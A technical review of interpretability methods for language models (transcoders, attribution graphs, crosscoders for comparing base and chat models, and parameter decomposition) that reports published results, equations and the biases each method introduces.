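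They trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the same MLPs, with the same 8 billion tokens, dictionary size and $k$. The SAEs took the MLP's output as input and reconstructed it, so both methods had the same target. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested the labels. The last two columns show how much the language model's prediction loss increases when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's. $k$ is 32 throughout.

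| Model | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: skip | Simulation: SAE | Simulation: skip | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 0.28 | 0.47 | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 0.34 | 0.44 | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 0.35 | 0.44 | 1.60% | 0.53% |

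Paulo and colleagues also trained a transcoder without the skip connection on Pythia-160M. It scored 85.4% on fuzzing, so nearly all of the gain in readability came from the new objective. But it raised the prediction loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did, so the better reconstruction came from the skip connection. Nobody labels what passes through the skip connection, and they left its analysis to later work.

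If readability is partly a product of the method, a higher score could mean more bias. Both methods used the same text, sparsity limit and labelling model, so none of these explains the gap by itself. But only the transcoder's input includes the token's embedding directly. This may make it easier to form single-word latents, which get good labels even in random networks. Measuring token entropy or training transcoders on a random network would help test this.

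Comparing the methods on a model with known units is more informative. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 most active on each token. Most of these neurons are easy to label. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, both with 8,192 latents and $k = 8$, and found the latent closest to each neuron's output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder also did better with other values of $k$ and other sparsity rules.

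The SAE failed even though its assumptions hold exactly here. Every MLP output is a sum of at most 8 of 8,192 fixed directions, but learning to reconstruct the outputs was not enough to find those directions. The transcoder's success is harder to generalise to ordinary MLPs because, unlike them, this one already has the form of a transcoder.

### The right output by a different method

Two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps, and a transcoder can likewise match a layer's outputs without copying its method. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) gives a simple example. A layer computes the absolute value of each input number separately, using two neurons per number:

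$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i) .$$

Most numbers in the training data are zero, and the rest lie between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear in 5% of the data. The layer does nothing special with $p$, but the transcoder learned a latent for it, which contributes

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b) .$$

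If $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the latent has strength $3 - 2 = 1$ on $p$ and correctly returns $(1, 1, 1)$. This takes one active latent, whereas the layer's own method needs three, so the sparsity penalty favours it. But if the first input drops to 0.9, the layer returns $(0.9, 1, 1)$, while the latent has strength $2.9 - 2 = 0.9$ and returns $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. The outputs differ because each of the transcoder's outputs depends on all three inputs.

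The Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes with each input, exposes the difference. For the first three numbers at $p$, it is

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{latent}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Olah proposes adding a penalty on this difference, $\lVert J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$. Calculating both matrices in full would take a lot of compute, but comparing their effects on random vectors gives the same result on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the latent for $p$ but left some of the others slightly tilted.

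Olah calls the work very preliminary and points out two problems. A transcoder can artificially improve its match to the layer's Jacobian by learning barely active latents with large weights, which change the Jacobian with little effect on sparsity. And if a real layer uses superposition, its neurons respond slightly to features that are absent, so a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would also copy this interference.

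The effect in the toy example requires only repeated data and a sparsity penalty, and training a transcoder on human text involves both. Web text often repeats set phrases, legal notices and fragments of code. A latent for one of these would be easy to label, even if the model processes that text with the same general units it uses elsewhere. Training the transcoder to predict a layer's output therefore doesn't remove the bias towards readable combinations.

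### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A model may build up one feature over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then needs a similar latent in every one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders to avoid this. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is

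$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} ,$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the strengths of the latents that read from layer $\ell'$. Ameisen and colleagues trained these on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest dictionary for the research model took over from all of its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts.

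To study one prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and add correction terms that make up for the reconstruction errors. The input to each latent, before its threshold, is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and correction terms. These contributions are the arrows in an attribution graph. The researchers remove the weak ones, group similar latents by hand, label the groups and test the result by changing latents in the original model. Deciding which latents belong together is a further human choice.

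The graphs are only partly faithful to the original model. When the same change was made in the replacement model and the original, its effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

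Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. On a prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version reduced to latents in the first layer. The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of a latent's decoder vectors when they are concatenated into one vector. Concatenating four vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length 2, so one latent that writes to four layers is penalized less than four latents that write to one layer each. Experimenters demonstrated this with a small hand-built network. Its first layer computes whether exactly one of two inputs is true, for two pairs of inputs, and its second layer computes whether both results are positive. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second.

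### How a model adds 36 and 59

The best-known unexpected finding from attribution graphs is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. Given 36 + 59, the model follows several paths in parallel. On one, latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a latent for sums near 92. On another, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to one for sums ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

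Interventions mostly support the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the latents for 9, the model answered 91, although using the last digit of 6 + 6 would have given 92.

The latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" is also active in text that isn't an arithmetic problem. In one list of references, it helps the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. Volume 0 would have fallen in 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36. Replacing this latent with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

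Ameisen and colleagues first mislabelled this latent as representing sums ending in 5, because in ordinary text examples the next number often ended in 5. They saw the mistake only after plotting the latent's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most domains have no such complete test, and a plausible but wrong label like this one would have gone uncorrected there.

Part of the procedure follows from how latents work. Before its threshold, a latent's input is a weighted sum, so separate contributions from two numbers have to satisfy

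$$h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4) .$$

A latent for "the sum is 5" would need a positive input for both pairs on the left. At least one pair on the right would then also give it a positive input, so the latent would be active on a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, such as the latents for particular pairs of final digits. Ameisen and colleagues note that the same constraint applies to the model's neurons, so these latents may reflect the architecture more than human concepts of arithmetic.

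*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) suggests a different description, based on neurons in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Removing all the layer's other neurons lowered accuracy only from 95% to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. A period of 2 separates odd from even numbers, and a period of 10 tracks the last digit.

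None of these concepts is really new. People have words for approximate size, last digits and remainders, and "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" is human-readable even in the strict sense. The procedure is surprising, though. It combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, which reading the labels one at a time would not have revealed. Arithmetic is also an unusually easy case. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that latents with quite different roles share labels such as "harmful request", so latents with a familiar label could still differ in ways people don't have concepts for.

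Planning also involves a familiar kind of latent in an unexpected place. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, Haiku sometimes activates a latent for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", and then writes the line to lead up to that word. Lindsey and colleagues found such latents in about half of the poems they examined.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used transcoders to look for planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model activates a latent for "accountant", which helps it choose "an" over "a". When models had failed to choose "an", strengthening such latents made them more likely to choose it, while strengthening random latents did not help. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but rarely planned the line around it. Hanna and Ameisen selected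 latents that promote the planned word or whose top examples often contain it, so their search could only find plans that correspond to words.

### Latents that copy neurons

The largest recent test of faithfulness covers 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many latents nearly copy a single neuron, with input and output directions that closely match the neuron's. In the late layers of Gemma models, these neuron-like latents made up 6% of the dictionary and 58% of all latent activations for the smallest model, and 37% of the dictionary and 83% of activations for the largest.

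The neuron-like latents also seem to provide most of the transcoder's faithfulness to the MLP. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron-like latents alone gave about the same similarity, while the other latents reached only about 0.05. In one training setup, the other latents also stayed much closer to their random starting directions.

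Larger dictionaries added few stable latents, meaning latents that recurred when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained with another seed. With about 32,000 latents, 9,800 were stable, and 7,600 of those were neuron-like. With a million latents, 22,000 were stable, and 10,500 of those were neuron-like. The other 11,500 might reflect real combinations of neurons, or they might recur because every run has the same sparsity bias.

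Transcoder latents detect two-word phrases much better than individual neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common phrases from web text and found the latent and the neuron that best detected each one. The text that activated the latent most strongly contained the phrase in 76% of cases, while the text that activated the neuron most strongly almost never did. These latents are easy to read, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents the phrases as units. If a transcoder behaved as in Olah's toy model, it would memorise common phrases like these.

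Further evidence comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction for their output. Their method reconstructed the MLPs less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what transcoders capture therefore improves reconstruction but has little effect on the predictions.

This evidence does not establish that neurons are the model's units. The Jacobian only describes small changes to the input. The strongest activations of neurons are about as readable as those of latents, but their weaker activations are less readable. In one case, three neurons with mixed meanings were active for "red", and transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons represented the colour more cleanly. Korznikov and colleagues trained an MLP with 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate one of their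 sparse layers. Each new neuron drew mainly on about 150 of the original neurons, so copying the new neurons would not have recovered the original ones.

For addition, transcoder latents largely match neurons. In a transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of latents that match the 28 addition neurons lowered accuracy from 94% to 31%.

Neurons also provide a check on the dictionary's bias, because the language model's training produces them without a researcher's sparsity penalty. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and needed only about 200 neurons to reproduce the behaviour almost completely. They then asked the model for the capital of the state containing a given city, a task that Lindsey and colleagues had studied with a cross-layer transcoder. In both studies, the model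 first identified the state, such as Texas for Dallas, and then its capital. Finding this readable intermediate step therefore does not require a learned dictionary, although the researchers chose a question whose steps they could already name.

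## Crosscoders: one dictionary for several layers or models

SAEs and transcoders describe one model at a time, and their dictionaries are hard to compare afterwards, because even two SAEs for the same model differ from seed to seed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, instead trained a single dictionary on several sets of activations at once. The sets can come from different layers or from different models. If $x^m$ is the activation in model $m$, a crosscoder computes

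$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m e_i^m \cdot x^m + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^m = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^m + b^m ,$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert_2 .$$

Each latent has one strength $f_i$ on a given token but a separate decoder direction $d_i^m$ in each model. The penalty multiplies the strength by the sum of those directions' lengths.

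The lengths also indicate which models a latent belongs to. Suppose one model is a base model, which only predicts text, and the other is the chat model that developers made from it by further training. The relative norm of a latent is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right).$$

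If both directions have length 1, $\Delta$ is 0.5 and the latent counts as shared. If the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction 0.05, $\Delta$ is 0.975 and the latent counts as exclusive to the chat model.

An exclusive latent might represent a concept that the other model lacks. Researchers can find such a latent by comparing the lengths of its decoder vectors, without a list of human concepts and before anyone labels it. In principle, they could therefore use a crosscoder to find a latent that nobody has words for.

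However, the form of the penalty affects whether exclusive latents appear. Suppose a latent's two directions have lengths 1 and 0.1. If the penalty is the sum of the lengths, it equals 1.1, and removing the shorter direction lowers the penalty by 0.1. If the penalty is the length of both directions joined into one long vector, it equals 1.005, and removing the shorter direction lowers it by only 0.005. The sum therefore pushes short directions to zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the single-vector version does not produce exclusive latents.

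Decoder lengths can also mislead across layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. Most latents were strongest in one layer and faded in the layers around it, often gradually, while their directions shifted from layer to layer. One concept could therefore appear as many unrelated directions in separate SAEs. But *fmxcoders*, a paper on a modified crosscoder, reports that only one or two layers effectively drive each latent in a standard crosscoder, even though the decoder lengths are spread evenly across layers.

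### Exclusive latents that are hard to read

Lindsey and colleagues also used a crosscoder with a million latents to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, exclusive to the base model and exclusive to the finished model. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand latents. A few of these had obvious meanings, but the researchers could not immediately interpret most of them.

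In comparisons by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. Unfamiliar concepts might produce this pattern, but the researchers found a simpler explanation. A shared latent can lower the reconstruction error in two models, while an exclusive latent can lower it in only one. When the dictionary is too small to represent everything, an exclusive latent has to combine several things to reduce the error enough to be included.

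They reproduced this with artificial activations. With 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. For real models, they then required about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents to be shared and penalized these only 10–20% as much as the rest. After this change, most exclusive latents had a single meaning, such as tool use or chatbot behaviour. The unreadable latents had therefore come largely from how the dictionary was divided between shared and exclusive latents, so unreadability is poor evidence for alien concepts.

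### Two ways to invent a difference

Even a readable latent that appears exclusive to one model may represent something both models have. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty can cause this error.

They call the first **complete shrinkage**. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and $\lambda = 1$. Representing it fully in the base model would remove a squared error of 0.09 but add a penalty of 0.3. The loss is lowest when the base direction is zero and the concept is represented at half strength in the chat model. The latent then has $\Delta = 1$, although the base model has the concept too.

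The second is **latent decoupling**. Suppose both models represent apology in the same way in letters, but only the chat model also represents it this way for requests it will refuse, and only the base model also does in forum posts. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent for the letters and an exclusive latent for each of the other contexts. But the two exclusive latents can replace the shared one if both are also active on the letters. With directions of length 1, a shared latent of strength 1 has a penalty of $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$ on a letter, and the two exclusive latents have a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. The loss is the same, and the less accurate dictionary uses one fewer latent.

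To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues use a test called latent scaling. They take a latent's chat direction and find the multiple of it that best fits a target $y^m$ in each model:

$$\beta^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\lVert \beta f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - y^m(x) \big\rVert_2^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}} .$$

$\nu$ should be near 0 if the concept is really absent from the base model and near 1 if both models have it equally. The test for shrinkage uses as its target whatever the crosscoder fails to reconstruct without that latent. In the example above, the multiples are $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ and $1/0.5 = 2$, so $\nu$ is 0.3. The test for decoupling uses the reconstruction itself as its target, because that is where the other latents supply the missing concept. A latent passes as specific to the chat model if $\nu$ is below 0.2 in the first test and below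 0.5 in the second.

BatchTopK should reduce both errors. It doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so a weak concept in the base model can keep its direction. On the letters, it also favours one active shared latent over two exclusive ones. Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with the same data, 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. They repeated the comparison on other pairs of models, including a medical model and a model with extra training in reasoning. In the table, a latent counts as exclusive to the further-trained model if its $\Delta$ is at least 0.9, and as falsely exclusive if its $\nu$ is also above 0.6.

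| Models compared | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

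This is the clearest measured case of a sparsity prior creating a false conceptual difference. With the same models and text, changing the sparsity rule removed most of the apparent differences. BatchTopK still captured real differences. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$ in each Gemma crosscoder, 301 had ratios below 0.2 with BatchTopK, compared with 13 with L1.

A causal test supports this. Minder and colleagues added the chat model's version of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response with either crosscoder. The two crosscoders therefore captured about the same amount of the behavioural difference but distributed it differently among their latents.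 With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 latents with the higher $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. With L1, a high $\Delta$ didn't predict a larger effect.

The false latents also had lower auto-interpretation scores, so removing them left a more readable set. One BatchTopK latent exclusive to the chat model activates when a user states something false. Another responds to personal questions, activating at 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". Others correspond to different reasons for refusing. When the researchers strengthened one of these and asked how to make cheese, the model at first refused on safety grounds. Strengthening another made the model warn about stereotypes.

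BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. A latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each of two models has a total benefit of 1.2, so it displaces one that lowers the error by 1 in a single model. When Minder and colleagues chose the active latents separately for each model, they got more exclusive latents but also more decoupling. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts. The small number of exclusive latents is therefore not a neutral count of the concepts that further training added.

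A random baseline can help here. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, trains a second crosscoder after shuffling the conditions being compared. It counts the differences as resolved only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many exclusive latents as the shuffled one.

### Models from different developers

A chat model inherits most of its representations from its base model, so comparing models with separate origins gives a better chance of finding unfamiliar concepts. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The models in each pair split text into different tokens, so the researchers matched activations at points where both had read the same text.

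They reserved part of the dictionary for each model and fixed the other model's decoder directions for those latents at zero. On artificial data, this recovered more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model, but usually also produced more false positives. For real models, they added a check that doesn't use the dictionary. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, translated a latent's direction through it, and strengthened the original direction in the first model and the translated one in the second. A judge then rated how similar the effects were. The latents below received the maximum exclusivity score.

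| Model | Exclusive latent | Effect of changing its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | more made answers propaganda-like, less made them more truthful |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | more produced claims of American superiority |
| GPT-OSS-20B | refusal on copyright grounds | more made it refuse a sandwich recipe, less disabled refusals |
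| GPT-OSS-20B | identity as ChatGPT | more made it claim to be ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek model | alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | more made answers propaganda-like, less removed censorship |

Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political latents, but not the copyright one, so the method can find differences that researchers did not know to look for. But their search was biased towards differences that are easy to name, because they first selected latents whose automatic labels suggested something concerning. Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only four of five training runs.

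An exclusive latent doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may have the concept of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. They claim only that Qwen has a direction for it with no linear counterpart in Llama. These latents thus show that models use familiar concepts differently, which is a weaker finding than a difference in ontology.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models with different architectures on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. One was an ordinary, or dense, model, and the other was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its MLPs on each token. Their crosscoder had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts, but the three groups were not clearly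 separated. The researchers did not examine what the latents mean.

Many of the shared latents in a standard crosscoder had nearly perpendicular directions in the two models. This was taken as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates sharing, but that inference is doubtful. Models with separate random starting points have no common coordinate system, so even the same concept would probably have unrelated directions in the two models.

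Larger models may be a better place to look for new concepts. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes and looked for groups of layers that share latents. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger ones, which suggests that new representations appear with scale. Lindsey and colleagues did not determine what these representations are, and they used an L1 penalty, which exaggerated differences in Minder and colleagues' experiments.

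### Agreement between models that read the same text

The models in these comparisons share most latents, which might suggest that the models have found natural concepts. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the broader hypothesis that representations become more similar as networks grow, which suggests that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

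*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest example of a shared dictionary, trained for four small models from different families. All four models used most latents about equally, and the dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. When each model's 128 latents for a token were selected independently, an average of 59 were common to all four models. Ognev and colleagues then froze the dictionary and attached a model from another laboratory by training only a new encoder and decoder. The shared dictionary fitted this model about as well as a dictionary of its own.

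Part of this agreement comes from the objective, which rewards using one model's latent strengths to reconstruct another model's activations. The models also use the shared latents somewhat differently. Scores for how strongly each latent affects the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models.

A more basic problem is that the text alone can make latents look shared. If a crosscoder were trained on two of the lookup tables described earlier, with different random vectors for the same words, it could again have one latent for each word, now with a direction of length 1 in each table. Every latent would have $\Delta = 0.5$ and count as shared, although neither table has learned anything. The agreement would come entirely from running the same text through both.

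Real untrained networks also have similar activations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using CKA, a similarity index that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry up to rotation and scale. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training made them less alike. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data statistics, not to a common model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that measured similarity also depends on the data used for the comparison.

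Some agreement survives better controls. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes work by Gröger and colleagues that compares similarity scores with those for shuffled data. After this correction, most of the growth in overall similarity with model size disappeared, but agreement on which inputs are nearest neighbours still increased. A lookup table also can't explain every shared latent. Ognev and colleagues found one in all four models that responds to the same kind of evaluation in two languages. But they found it by searching for concepts already known from the interpretability literature, and all four models were trained on human writing.

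Agreement of this kind is evidence that the models have learned the same regularities. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a similarly modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on the statistics of whatever produced their observations. For language models, this includes both the world and the way people divide it into words. If human writing makes certain concepts useful for prediction, any good predictor will tend to learn them.

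Separating these influences requires models with less text in common. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) looks for structure common to different languages in the Goldfish models, each trained on only one of 350 languages. Latents shared by such models could not come from shared sentences or vocabulary, but they could still come from human concepts, because speakers of different languages have similar bodies and senses and write about many of the same things.

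## Parameter decomposition: splitting the weights instead of the activations

SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders learn from activations, which depend on the input text as well as the model. Parameter decomposition splits up the model's weights, which don't change with the input. If the readability of latents comes mainly from the statistics of activations, the units found in the weights might look quite different from those latents.

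However, a weight matrix has no unique division into parts. Take a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged, where the first stands for "French" and the second for "legal text":

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

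The first sum has one part for French and one for legal text. The second has a part for French legal text, in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a part for the perpendicular direction. Both sums reproduce the weights exactly, so the weights alone don't determine which is right. The main methods choose between them based on how the network behaves on a body of text.

### From whole components to rank-one pieces

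Apollo Research, which published the post on the problems of decomposing activations, also developed the first of these methods. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and divides it into components that add up to the original. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. For example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, one component could contain all of those weights. Removing that component would change the output only on texts that use the fact.

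Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the top $k$ components and trains them to reproduce the original output. On three toy networks with known mechanisms, APD recovered the mechanisms with small errors. One of the networks computed more functions than it had neurons, and APD still found a component for each function.

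APD is hard to scale because every component is as large as the whole network. It also works only for a narrow range of settings, including $k$, and the gradients it relies on are often poor estimates of what removing a component would do. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) dealt with all three problems. They split each weight matrix into small pieces, trained a second network to predict which pieces matter on a given input, and checked the predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces. SPD solved toy problems on which APD had failed, but they did not try it on a language model.

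In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied parameter decomposition to a small language model. They found random removals too weak a test at this scale, so they added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination of removals. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

### How VPD works

VPD first writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents,

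$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} .$$

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix. Given an input $x$, it computes the number $v_c \cdot x$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents goes into a remainder.

A second network then gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. This network is a transformer that reads the model's activations from all layers and all positions, including later ones. Its published dimensions imply roughly 400 million parameters in its layers alone, about six times as many as the model under study. VPD can therefore list the few subcomponents that matter on a token, but it relies on a large, uninterpreted network to identify them.

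The importances set limits on how far each subcomponent can be scaled down. Its mask is

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c , \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1 ,$$

and the model runs with the weights $W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}$ in place of $W$. If $g_c = 1$, the mask has to be 1 and the subcomponent stays. If $g_c = 0$, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and the model's predictions should be the same for all of them. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the model should also work without it.

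Nobody can test every combination of masks, so VPD samples some at random and has the adversary choose others. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in the model's predictions under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in its predictions under the adversary's masks |
| Importance minimality | high causal importances |
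| Frequency minimality | subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder size | weights that the subcomponents leave out |

For a batch of $N$ tokens, the two minimality losses are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,c} g_{t,c}^{\,p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,c} g_{t,c}^{\,p}\, \log_2\!\Big(1 + \sum_{t'} g_{t',c}^{\,p}\Big) .$$

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the first loss comes closer to counting the important subcomponents. The second loss favours narrow subcomponents over broad ones. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, a subcomponent that is fully important on 500 tokens adds 4.48 to this loss, while two that are each fully important on 250 tokens together add 3.99.

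Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the frequency loss partly because some subcomponents seemed to be doing two unrelated jobs. They also justify it by description length, since frequently used subcomponents have to be specified more precisely. But the initial reason was a human judgement about which uses belong together, and the loss pushes the decomposition towards subcomponents that are active in fewer contexts, which are usually easier to name.

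### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

A weaker test would remove all the unimportant subcomponents at once and check that the output stays the same, but this can go wrong. Suppose a decomposition splits the copying matrix into four subcomponents: A for French, B for legal text, C for French legal text, and D, which is C with its sign reversed. C and D cancel, so the four add up to the original matrix.

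On the input $(3, 4)$, C alone returns $(3, 4)$. On purely French or purely legal text, A or B alone gives the right answer. Each input therefore seems to need only one subcomponent, whereas a decomposition into just A and B would need both on French legal text. The decomposition into A, B, C and D passes the weak test and looks sparser, although C and D don't correspond to anything in the matrix.

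VPD also tests mixed cases. Keeping A and B while removing D gives $(6, 8)$ on the input $(3, 4)$, twice the correct output. The decomposition can avoid this error only by marking more subcomponents as important, which removes its apparent advantage. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which each training text has its own component that reproduces the right output on that text alone. Such a set would be a lookup table that someone could build without examining the network's weights.

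The requirement also makes explanations easier to combine. If one set of components explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second text, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

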